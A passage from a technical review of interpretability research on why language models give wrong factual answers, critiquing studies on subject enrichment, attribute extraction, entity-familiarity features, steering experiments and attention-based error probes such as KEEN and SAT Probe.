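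The rank itself can't serve as that flag, because a researcher applying the rule to "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" must already know the correct city to look up its rank. The lens puts 320 tokens in Llama-2's top 1% at every layer, and nothing marks any of them as the correct answer.

The rule also assigns every error to one of its two types, because any error that remains after the cut counts as an extraction error. This is not evidence that recall fails in only two ways. Some of Yu and colleagues' examples look like neither failure. Llama-2 completed a sentence about Vladimir Nabokov's birthplace with "Russia", but the dataset's answer is Germany. Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg, so the model was right and the dataset was wrong, yet the rule labels this an extraction error. In another example, the model continued "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April" instead of "Ukraine".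 The rule labels this an enrichment error, though the model may just have been completing the sentence with a date.

The rule would also give wrongly learned facts a misleading label. If a model had learned the wrong birthplace for Brenda Johnston, the true city would rank low and the rule would report an enrichment error, even if the vector at "Johnston" contained a lot of information about her. The rank measures whether one attribute is present, which is narrower than the "insufficient subject attribute knowledge" that Yu and colleagues infer from it.

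The cut can also be too lenient, because the gold answer can pass it by chance. If the answer's rank were random and independent at each of 32 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once with probability 1 − 0.99³² ≈ 27%. Adjacent layers resemble each other, which should lower this figure, but the names of large countries and common languages probably rank well for many subjects, which should raise it. Chance can't account for most of Llama-2's 77.9% share of extraction errors. It is a more serious concern for GPT-J, whose share was 32.7%, because the same calculation for its 28 layers gives 25%. Comparing the gold answer's rank with the ranks of other plausible answers to the same question would help to settle this.

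### Do the two types differ in other ways?

Yu and colleagues sorted the errors by how highly MLP outputs rank the gold answer, so some of their further evidence follows from the sorting. They plot how strongly the same outputs favour that answer in each layer, and find much lower values for enrichment errors than for extraction errors.

Their causal test is more informative. They added random noise to the subject's token vectors, kept the noise that weakened the model's preference for the wrong answer over the gold one, and swapped individual activations between the noisy and original runs. Early MLPs at the subject had the largest effects for enrichment errors, while late attention at the end of the prompt had the largest effects for extraction errors. The sorting rule doesn't mention attention, so this result was not guaranteed. However, the noisy runs still favoured the wrong answer on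 average. According to the appendix, the noise reduced the average log ratio of wrong to gold answer from 11.7 to 2.3, which is still about ten to one with natural logarithms.

Yu and colleagues then compared the two types on four other features, to check that the categories were more than a product of their method:

| Average over the three models | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors | Needs the gold answer? |
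|---|---|---|---|
| Association of subject with gold answer | 0.47 | 1.17 | Yes |
| Association of subject with model's answer | 0.81 | 1.69 | No |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Entropy of the prediction | 4.54 | 4.76 | No |

Robustness is the share of noise samples that failed to make the model prefer the gold answer. Noise therefore made the model prefer it in 14% of samples for enrichment errors and 55% for extraction errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction error the model has already retrieved the right answer and is "one step away" from choosing it. The difference is large and their explanation is plausible, but repeating the measurement requires the gold answer.

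Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so higher entropy means less certainty. Yu and colleagues write that the model is less certain when it makes enrichment errors, but the entropies in their table imply that it is more certain.

This contradiction probably comes from an earlier draft. In the first version of *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, from March 2024, Yu and colleagues sorted errors by whether early or late layers had the larger causal effect. For Llama-2 alone, that rule gave entropies of 4.39 for early-layer errors and 4.17 for late-layer errors, which matches the sentence. They then changed the rule and averaged over three models, which reversed the order of the numbers, but they left the sentence almost unchanged. The last revision, from June 2024, still contains both the sentence and the conflicting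 numbers. A researcher who wanted to use uncertainty as a sign of weak enrichment would get opposite answers from the text and the table about whether to look for high or low uncertainty.

Even if the direction were settled, these comparisons would not be enough for a forecast, because they compare one type of error with the other, and a forecast has to distinguish errors from correct answers.

The first version included a detector that needs gold answers only during training, but the revision left it out. Yu and colleagues replaced the ratio of wrong to gold answer with the log probability of the model's own answer, estimated how much each of many internal components affected it, and trained a logistic regression on these estimates. In five-fold cross-validation on GPT-2 XL, the detector correctly classified 70.7% of ParaRel prompts, 69.8% of Natural Questions (real Google queries) and 60.8%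 of TruthfulQA (questions designed to elicit common misconceptions). Guessing would score 50%. The best rival features, which used gradients and activations instead of causal measurements, scored 69.9%, 68.3% and 60.1%, which is 0.7 to 1.5 points lower.

That is a forecast of sorts, but it tests little of the explanation, because the classifier could weight thousands of features in any direction and did not use the distinction between enrichment and extraction. If prompts were assigned to folds at random, different wordings of the same fact could also have appeared in both training and test sets.

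### Reading an answer and selecting it

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, studied the end of the process, at the last position of the prompt. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions each from PopQA, a dataset about entities that range from famous to obscure. They counted a failure when the first token of the gold answer was not the model's top choice among tokens containing a letter or digit.

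For each failure, they checked whether the gold answer was readable, meaning it could be decoded from the middle layers. They applied the logit lens to layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the network and required the gold token to outscore up to eight decoys, which were answers to other questions about the same relation. For a birthplace question, for example, the right city has to outscore other cities. Comparing against decoys guards against the problem with common names in the 1% cut.

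Between 23.2% and 41.8% of failures were readable in this way, depending on the model. Ruscio and Thompson repeated the test with a tuned lens, which corrects the logit lens for each layer, and with a trained probe. The tuned lens found 33.3–42.5% of failures readable, and the probe found 27.2–30.8%. A probe trained on random labels flagged 10.0–14.9%, close to the 11% expected from picking one of nine candidates at random. So some wrong answers come from models whose middle layers favour the right one. It is less certain which errors these are, because all three methods agreed on only 9.8–16.0% of failures.

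Whether the model selects the gold answer depends on the selection margin:

margin = score of gold token − score of its strongest alternative

The scores are logits, the numbers that the output layer turns into probabilities. A negative margin means that another token scores higher than the correct one. Under this definition of failure, the margin restates the outcome, so it necessarily separates failures from successes perfectly, apart from ties.

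Ruscio and Thompson used the margin to test what would repair a failure. The output layer has a vector for each token, and the token's score depends on how far the model's final state extends in that vector's direction. They call this distance "answer support" when the token is the gold token. In each failure, they set answer support to its median level in the same model's successes and left the rest of the state unchanged. This ranked the gold token first in 83.0–92.2% of failures. A random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%, and setting the strongest alternative's support to its usual level did so in 2.6–7.6%.

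These recovery rates may not show that the edit releases knowledge the model almost expressed. The edit pushes the state towards a token the researcher chose because it is correct, and pushing it towards another city would presumably make the model name that city instead. If the edit did release such knowledge, readable failures should be easier to repair. But when Ruscio and Thompson paired readable with unreadable failures that had similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 6.8 to 16.3 percentage points. The difference was statistically clear in five. They treat these comparisons as provisional because repeated questions may have mixed up some records, but they found the same tendency in five newer Qwen3 models whose records didn't have that flaw.

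The repair also usually does not extend beyond the first token. When the models continued writing after the edit, they produced a fully correct answer for only 30.5–38.0% of the failures.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the model itself can supply the missing support. For 18 to 45 questions per model, one prompt format produced the right answer and another failed. Researchers copied the activations at the last position, three quarters of the way through the network, from the successful prompt into the failing one. This recovered the right answer's first token in 55.6–88.9% of cases, compared with at most 12.0% when the activations came from a successful prompt about a different fact. Here too, researchers need the right answer to know which prompt succeeded.

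### Why the failed repairs were so predictable

Ruscio and Thompson could identify almost exactly which failures the edit would not repair. Their criterion uses the state before the edit. Let T be the target level of answer support, π the current level, L the length of the gold token's output vector, and c the overlap between the gold token's direction and the alternative's output vector. The criterion is the excess

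e = (alternative's score) + (T − π)c − TL

When the excess e is positive, they predict that the edit won't repair the failure. Across the eight models, 377 of 3,170 failures had a positive excess, and the edit repaired none of them. It repaired all but 14 of the other 2,793.

Each part of the formula describes what the edit does, so the 99.6% success rate is less remarkable than it would be for a forecast. Suppose L is 1.2 and π is 5, so the gold token scores 6, and the alternative scores 11. Raising answer support from 5 to 10 lifts the gold token's score to 12. The alternative's score also rises, because the two directions overlap. If c is 0.1, it rises by 5 × 0.1 to 11.5, so e is −0.5 and the gold token overtakes it. If c is 0.3, it rises to 12.5, so e is 0.5 and the alternative stays ahead.

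A positive excess is therefore equivalent to the alternative still scoring higher after the edit. With exact arithmetic, a repaired failure cannot have a positive excess. The experiment could show only how often a third token or a tie interfered, which happened 14 times. Ruscio and Thompson say this themselves, describing the criterion as "an exact consequence of the edit" and not an independent test of what caused the error. The criterion also applies only to prompts that the model is already known to have failed.

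The share of failures with a positive excess is an empirical result about the models. It was 7.3–16.4% in the original eight models but 50.7% in the smallest Qwen3 model, where setting answer support repaired only 47.0% of failures. In the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 14 billion parameters, the share was 14.3%, and the same edit repaired 85.4% of failures.

An earlier version of the study reached a different conclusion because of a measurement error. Models rescale their final state just before the output layer, a step called normalisation. The software already returned the rescaled state, and the original code rescaled it again. Ruscio and Thompson measured the effect by feeding the captured states through the output layer and comparing the resulting top token with the model's actual top token. The doubly normalised states gave the same token in 16–88% of cases, depending on the model,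 while the corrected states did so in 96–100%.

Qwen2.5-3B had the worst match, at 16%. In the earlier version, setting answer support had almost never changed that model's choice. Ruscio and Thompson had also divided the models into those limited by weak support for the answer and those limited by strong alternatives. With the corrected measurement, setting answer support repaired 90.7% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures, and they withdrew the division. They caution that the double normalisation may not explain the whole difference, because they also changed the prompts and the set of failures. The check that revealed the double normalisation used 50 prompts per model and no gold answers, and it would be a sensible first step for any forecast that uses a model's final state.

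### Replacing the gold answer

Most of these diagnoses have an answer-blind counterpart:

| Answer-dependent diagnosis | Answer-blind substitute |
|---|---|
| Rank of the gold answer at the subject | Strength of the subject representation, or the rank of the model's own answer there |
| How well attention promotes the gold answer over other attributes | Attention from the last position to the subject |
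| Whether the middle layers favour the gold answer | Whether they favour the answer the model finally gives, or a trained probe on the same layers |
| Selection margin | Confidence, entropy, or the gap between the model's top two tokens |
| Causal effect on the ratio of wrong to gold answer | Causal effect on the probability of the model's own answer |
| Whether another wording produces the gold answer | Agreement between answers to different wordings |

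The substitutes measure something different. For example, the selection margin equals the gap between the model's top two tokens when the model is right, but is negative when the model is wrong. The gap itself is positive in both cases, so its sign can't separate errors from correct answers. Errors may still tend to have smaller gaps, but researchers have to test that on data.

Some measurements depend only partly on having the right answer. The attributes rate of Geva and colleagues requires Wikipedia text about the subject, which may well contain the gold answer, though no one has to pick that answer out. A probe needs gold answers only for training.

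### Predicting how each type of error behaves

Researchers can still make predictions with a diagnosis that depends on the right answer if they don't use it to find errors. They can use it to sort the errors on held-out prompts with known answers, then predict how each type will respond to something they did not use in the sorting.

Several studies sort errors by what the model knows. *HACK* (2025) classifies them by knowledge and certainty. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two scientists in questions from ScientistQA, and separately asked about the two facts that decided each choice. One Claude configuration got both facts right in 76.34% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 18.99% of those cases. These mistakes made up 60.66% of all its errors. The figures imply an error rate of about 40% when it missed at least one fact.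 Missing knowledge therefore roughly doubled the risk of error, but did not account for most errors.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates errors that some change of wording, instruction or decoding setting can correct from those that no such change corrects. It explicitly predicts that the first group will respond to easy fixes when the model is run and that the second will need new knowledge. This prediction is circular unless the fixes differ from the changes used to sort the errors.

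The lens rule of Yu and colleagues avoids that overlap because it sorts errors without rewording the prompts. A researcher could freeze the rule, add decoys, sort the errors on fresh prompts, and predict that rewording will correct a larger share of extraction errors than of enrichment errors. The comparison should match subjects by popularity and gold answers by how common they are. If rewording corrected both types equally often, that would be evidence against the split, which the original classification could not have provided.

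Repairing errors is a second way to test the split between enrichment and extraction errors. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models with an objective that strengthened the gold answer in MLP outputs and suppressed the wrong answer in attention outputs. On reworded versions of Natural Questions items that Llama-2 had originally failed, accuracy reached 47.6%, compared with 41.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. They trained both parts of the objective together, so the gain doesn't show whether each part repairs the errors it should. If the split is right, training with the MLP part alone should mainly repair enrichment errors, and training with the attention part alone should mainly repair extraction errors.

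## Does a weak representation of the subject flag errors?

The recall account implies that a model will make more mistakes about subjects it represents weakly. Researchers can test this without the gold answer. In "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", they can measure the model's internal vector at "Johnston", before the prompt mentions a birthplace. Attention carries information only forward, so this vector is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about her birthplace, her employer or her spouse.

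One reading therefore covers every sentence that begins with her name. But if the model has learned where she works and not where she was born, both prompts will still get the same score. A question such as "Where was Brenda Johnston born?" reduces this problem slightly, because "Where" comes before the name and can affect the reading.

### Forecasting a subject's average

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, accept that limit and forecast how well a model will do on a subject overall. Their method, KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities), builds on the finding of Geva and colleagues that the vector at a subject's last token gathers many of its attributes. They gave each model the words "This document describes" followed by a name. They took the vectors at the end of the name from three neighbouring layers, about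 three quarters of the way through the network, then rescaled and averaged them. The forecast is

forecast = σ(θ · z)

where z is the averaged vector, θ is a list of learned weights, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Another version applies the logit lens first, so that z has one entry for each token in the vocabulary.

The probe's target is the share of questions about a subject that the model answers correctly. Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 subjects from PopQA and generated an average of 5.3 questions about each. They counted a question as correct if the model correctly answered at least one variant of it. The target therefore reflects whether the model can recall a fact at all more than whether it will answer a particular prompt correctly. They trained the probe on 65% of the subjects, used 15% for development and tested it on the other 20%. No subject appeared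 in more than one set, so the probe could not succeed by memorising names.

Across six models with up to 13 billion parameters, the forecasts from hidden states had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with actual accuracy, so they accounted for 34–46% of the variation in accuracy between subjects (the square of the correlation). No forecast could have accounted for all of it, because five questions per subject measure accuracy only roughly. For a subject on which the model is right half the time, the standard error is about 22 percentage points.

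Probes that read the last attention or MLP sublayer did somewhat worse, at 0.49 to 0.63. Wikipedia page views reached only 0.25 to 0.32, but raw view counts are a weak way to use popularity. In one test on biographies, the logarithm of page views came within 0.01 of KEEN.

KEEN, a probe trained only on questions, also worked on biographies without retraining. Gottesman and Geva compared its scores with FActScore, the share of claims in a biography written by the model that Wikipedia supports, and found correlations of about 0.6. KEEN had also worked on new subjects held out from training, but this test was harder.

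Gottesman and Geva used the enrichment account to choose where to probe, but the probe learned which features mattered from marked answers. In the vocabulary version, tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the forecast, while suffixes, numbers and abbreviations lowered it. This fits the expectation that a weakly enriched subject yields name fragments under the lens. It also fits a less interesting explanation, that the probe recognises kinds of subject. Pythia 12B answered 35% of questions correctly for the average subject, but 60% or more for three football clubs that scored highly on "Players". A probe's forecasts would therefore correlate with accuracy even if it only distinguished football clubs from harder kinds of subject. Testing KEEN within each kind would show how much of its success comes from such differences.

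### From averages to single questions

Even a perfect forecast of every subject's average would leave many individual errors undetected. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly about half of its subjects and 20% about the other half, with equally many questions about each. A forecast that gets both averages exactly right gives every question about a subject the same score. A randomly chosen correct answer then scores higher than a randomly chosen error with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They tie with probability 0.32, and ties count as half, so

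AUROC = 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.80

If the two averages were 60% and 40%, the same perfect forecast would score only 0.60. Among questions about a single person, it would always score 0.5, because every comparison is a tie.

In an example from Gottesman and Geva, KEEN predicts that a model will be 55% truthful about Napoleon. This score doesn't indicate whether the model can name the military academy he attended. A score for Obama likewise couldn't flag "Chicago" as a wrong birthplace. Cheang and colleagues treat errors that draw on strong associations, like the one between Obama and Chicago, as a separate type.

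In one of Gottesman and Geva's experiments, further training caused errors that KEEN missed. They trained LLaMA2 7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects. Accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 16 percentage points on average, and its KEEN score, from a probe they had fitted before this training, rose by 0.18. Accuracy on other subjects fell, but their scores hardly changed. For 85 of them, average accuracy dropped from 50% to 24% while the average score went from 0.46 to 0.49.

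The researchers then took the subject's vectors from an intermediate layer and inserted them into the second-to-last layer, bypassing the layers between. This raised accuracy by 24 points, almost to its original level. The subject representations evidently still held the facts, but the later layers failed to use them. A measure of enrichment is likely to miss such errors. However, Gottesman and Geva picked those 85 subjects for the gap between score and accuracy, so the result only explains misses that were already known.

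### Features for known and unknown names

Whereas KEEN combines thousands of numbers, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looks for single features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. It uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many are active only when one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a tone, is present.

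They began with players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, to complete sentences about them. They called a subject known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest. For every feature in every layer, they then calculated

separation = share of known subjects with the feature active − share of unknown subjects with it active

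at the last token of the name. They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown subjects. For each purpose they kept the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of subject was highest. One of the two chosen features in the 2B model is active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", the other on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men", an invented film.

The researchers found these features by searching, though they chose to search at the end of the name based on the recall account. Each chosen feature was active almost exclusively on one of the two groups in the training data. But discarding some subjects may have removed mixed cases, such as a film whose director the model knows but whose other details it doesn't. These cases are the hardest for a per-question forecast, so the clean separation between the groups overstates how well the features would do on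 ordinary prompts.

Ferrando and colleagues also applied the features unchanged to 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Songs that activated the unknown-entity feature | Songs that activated the known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

This is a frozen test on new subjects, and the result is in the expected direction in all three models. But it tests recognition rather than the correctness of answers, and the warning is inconsistent. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature stayed inactive for 47% of songs the model had probably never encountered. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with older text.

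To predict actual errors, they searched again and found a different feature. They took chat models, removed every question the model refused to answer, and compared activations before correct and wrong answers. They read the features at a token that follows the whole question, so the signal could vary between questions about the same subject. In the chat model Gemma 2B IT, the feature that did best on the training prompts reached an AUROC of 0.732 on held-out prompts. With a threshold set on validation data, its F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, was 0.72. Flagging every answer would score 0.67 if half of them were wrong.

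The feature is also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". This makes it a plausible sign of uncertainty, but it doesn't follow from enrichment, so a researcher who knew only the recall account could not have identified it in advance. The test also covered the same kinds of subject as the search, except players, because the model refused almost all questions about them.

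### What steering the features shows

Ferrando and colleagues also changed the recognition features directly. Adding the unknown-entity direction to the residual stream made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and could make it refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals slightly and made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. Removing the unknown-entity direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer.

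The same features affected extraction. Steering towards "unknown" reduced the extraction heads' attention to the name, and steering towards "known" increased it. If this also happens without steering, failure to recognize the subject could itself cause weak extraction, which would make the two kinds of failure harder to separate.

But the added steering vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector it modified, which may push the network into states that no prompt produces. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore repeated the work with values that occur naturally. They reproduced the separation between known and unknown names and the effect of strong steering, but refusals barely changed when they kept the unknown-entity feature within its natural range. They also copied each feature's value from a prompt about an unknown subject into a matched prompt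 about a known one, which transferred only a small fraction of the difference in refusals between the two kinds of prompt. The same tests could detect an effect, since they found one for a separate refusal direction.

A model answers more accurately when a prompt uses someone's common name than when it uses a rare alias. Che and Li set the known-entity feature for the alias to the value it has for the common name, but accuracy did not recover. The feature seems to indicate familiarity without helping the model recall the facts that usually accompany it.

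They also tried a broader known–unknown direction, calculated from the average difference between known and unknown subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the direction at its natural value for unknown subjects strongly affected refusals, but removing the direction had a weak effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removal worked better than addition. So although one feature accounts for little of the effect, familiarity more generally may still play a role.

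*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an even sharper mismatch. At the last token of the prompt, one direction perfectly separated invented subjects from real ones, but it lowered the scores of refusal words and pushed the output towards fabrication. When asked for the capital of the invented country Norlandia, the model was mostly preparing to copy the country's name, and a logit lens reading at layer 25 put about 99% of the probability on "Nor".

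Such signals may still forecast errors. But if the model makes little use of the feature, a successful forecast is weak evidence that the feature helps cause them.

### When refusal is the default

Researchers at Anthropic traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can't find a record of him. The graph suggests that declining to answer is the default. Features that promote "can't answer" are active whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them.

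A familiar name such as "Michael Jordan" activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the default "can't answer" features, which lets the model answer "basketball". The researchers predicted this suppression from the Batkin example and then found it in the Jordan graph. When they activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport.

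The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. The known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

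These interventions support the explanation of this case, but the researchers already knew that the Karpathy answer was wrong and did not forecast errors on unseen prompts. They also had to use intervention strengths well above the features' natural values, and activating the unfamiliar-name features didn't make the model refuse the Jordan question. Che and Li found the same kind of gap in Gemma.

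The circuit suggests that errors should concentrate where the known-entity features are active enough to prevent a refusal but the fact is obscure. A researcher could test this by fixing a band of activation between the values for Karpathy and Jordan, applying it to new names, and counting wrong answers among those the model doesn't refuse. Simply predicting an error whenever familiarity is weak would probably work badly in such a model, because many of the weakest cases would end in refusals.

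Other models have a different default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 147. All 147 concerned events after its training cutoff, and nearly every question of that type mentioned a year. On obscure questions about earlier events, the model always answered and was wrong about two thirds of the time. Wrong answers had no distinctive feature, and Kazei describes them as the model's normal attempt to answer when the fact is missing. So even if both models represented an unfamiliar name equally weakly, Claude 3.5 Haiku would tend to refuse and Qwen3-1.7B would tend to answer incorrectly.

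### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

A model can recognize a person's name as real and still get facts about the person wrong. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four models from the Polish Bielik family about well-known, obscure and invented people and places. Simple measures of how activation was spread across the network separated well-known from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 at every model size. But the model with 1.5 billion parameters described none of 42 well-known athletes fully correctly, and the one with 11 billion described 19 fully correctly.

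Recognition is a poor substitute for enrichment, because a vector can encode that a name is familiar without containing the attribute needed to answer a question.

In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested the link between familiarity and errors on newer models. Brzezinka trained a probe to tell popular Polish subjects from invented ones, reading it at the end of a question such as "Who is X?". Its training data included no correctness labels and none of the test subjects. The direction of the prediction was also fixed, with lower familiarity scores expected to mean more errors. Of the error forecasts in these studies, this is the cleanest held-out test of familiarity alone.

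| Model | AUROC, real against invented | AUROC, correct against wrong (real subjects only) | Error rate over all test subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B | 0.934 | 0.764 | 84% |
| PLLuM-12B | 0.903 | 0.722 | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.859 | 0.914 | 98% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.871 | 0.409 | 60% |

The forecast worked in three of the four models. Qwen3's result is the least certain, because the model gave mostly correct answers about only 7 of 240 real subjects, and the confidence interval runs from 0.80 to 0.99. The apparent reversal in Gemma-4 comes mainly from how its answers were marked. Gemma-4 was the only model that refused to answer, and the judge, another language model, usually counted refusals as correct. Gemma-4 answered questions about 149 subjects and was mostly right about 13 of them, which is too few to estimate an AUROC.

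The probe may partly respond to how a name looks, since a classifier given only letter sequences separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.786. But familiarity still helped predict errors in Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after Brzezinka controlled for page views and the kind of subject. The test prompts the model for a general description ("Who is X?"), so, as with KEEN, the forecast applies to a subject and not to a particular fact about it.

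Comparing models before and after further training gives some evidence that the signal reflects their training text. PLLuM-12B is Mistral NeMo with additional training on Polish text. Among real Polish subjects, the correlation between familiarity scores and page views was 0.10 in the original model and 0.28 in PLLuM. In a Llama model, the same kind of training raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36. New text also changed the internal signal in the fine-tuning experiment with KEEN. However, a signal that matches popularity more closely does not necessarily forecast errors better.

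Kazei trained probes to predict correctness directly from activations at the end of the prompt, which can reflect the whole question. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline built from the question's text, topic and expected difficulty. On obscure questions alone, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Neither difference exceeded the variation between test folds. But on Llama 3.2 3B, probes beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points on balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA.

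Model size doesn't seem to explain the contrast, since a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model performed much like the smaller one. Kazei points out that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, and that the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe no such step. That training could have strengthened an internal sign of likely error in Llama. If so, the probe may be detecting an effect of later training, and its success on Llama would be poor evidence about how factual recall fails.

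## Does weak attention to the subject flag errors?

A measurement at "Obama" alone can't predict that the model will wrongly give "Chicago" as his birthplace, so a signal that predicts this error has to come from attribute extraction. The attention weights at "of", the last position of the prompt, can differ between a prompt about Obama's birthplace and one about his employer.

The simplest forecast is that a model will probably be wrong when the last position attends only weakly to the subject. The number of errors this forecast should catch depends on what the attention heads contribute to the answer.

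### How attention heads add up to an answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, traced individual attention heads on 106 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. A head's output at the last position sums contributions from the tokens it attends to. Each contribution raises or lowers the scores of possible next tokens, so the researchers could calculate how much of a head's effect on the score for "Italy" came from "Colosseum" and how much from "country of".

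Some heads, called subject heads, get more than ten times as much of this support from the subject as from the relation. They promote attributes of the subject whatever relation the prompt specifies. For example, one promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Relation heads have the opposite ratio and promote many answers of the right type, such as a range of countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. The MLPs at the last position also promote answers of the right type, but don't promote the correct one more than the others.

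"Italy" ranks first because it is both a country and an attribute of the Colosseum, so both sources raise its score and no single component has to select it. In Geva and colleagues' account, by contrast, attention extracts the requested attribute from the subject representation. The runners-up fit the additive account. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, "France" ranked first, followed by "Belgium", a country, and "Paris", an attribute of the tower.

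Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's top ten tokens, and it was usually the top one. Their study therefore doesn't show how errors arise, but the additive account suggests how they could.

### Too little information, or the wrong information

Suppose relation heads and MLPs give Honolulu and Chicago 3 points each and Portland 4, because these components favour some cities slightly. These numbers are invented, and the table adds the support from the subject heads in three situations:

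| City | Normal recall | A quarter of the usual attention to "Obama" | Usual attention, wrong attribute promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 3 + 2 = **5** | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 |
| Chicago | 3 + 0.8 = 3.8 | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 | 3 + 2 = **5** |
| Portland | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 0 = **4** | 4 + 0 = 4 |

When attention to the subject is weak, the model falls back on a generic answer, and a low-attention warning should catch the error. But when the subject heads wrongly promote "Chicago", they attend to "Obama" as strongly as they do in normal recall, so the warning misses the error. Warning on strong attention too would flag correct answers. To catch both kinds of error, a researcher would have to measure what information the heads move as well as how strongly they attend.

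Weak attention to the relation could cause another error, which checking attention to the subject would miss. When asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, the model might answer "Paris" because it gives too little support to countries as answers. Its attention to the tower would again look normal.

### SAT Probe

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, ran the first large test of whether attention to the subject predicts errors. They treat a factual query as a set of constraints. Each constraint consists of the tokens that name it and a verifier, a function that returns 1 if the answer satisfies the constraint and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is an error if it fails any constraint. A question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has one constraint, his name. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two, the author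 and the dates.

Their predictor, SAT Probe, uses the attention from the last position to the constraint's tokens. For head h in layer l, the feature is

A(l, h) = largest attention weight from the last position to any token of the constraint

The researchers take the largest weight because the last token of a name is sometimes uninformative. For "Kelly Oubre Jr.", the model attended mostly to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr.". Repeating the measurement for every head gives 1,024 features in Llama-2 7B and 5,120 in Llama-2 70B. A logistic regression turns them into a forecast:

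P(constraint satisfied) = σ(b + Σ w(l, h) × A(l, h))

The sum covers every layer and head, σ is the same function as in KEEN, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researchers used a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero. For a query with K constraints, they multiply the forecasts:

P(answer correct) = P(constraint 1 satisfied) × … × P(constraint K satisfied)

If the probe gives the author constraint a 0.8 probability of being met and the date constraint 0.5, it multiplies them to give the whole answer 0.4. This treats the constraints as independent, which may not be true. But unlike confidence in the whole answer, the separate forecasts also indicate which constraint the answer is likely to fail.

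The trained probe is answer-blind, but someone does have to mark which tokens form the constraint.

### How well it predicted errors

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the probe on Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their ten datasets contain over 40,000 prompts, and seven of the datasets have one constraint per prompt. They averaged results over ten random splits into training and test data. They compared the probe with confidence and, where available, popularity, measured by the number of site links on the subject's Wikidata page. For the largest model, the AUROCs on single-constraint prompts were:

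| Fact requested | Model accuracy | Popularity | Confidence | SAT Probe | SAT Probe with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's birth year | 66% | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 38% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 86% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Citizenship | 69% | – | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
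| Headquarters | 66% | – | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Mother tongue | 46% | – | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

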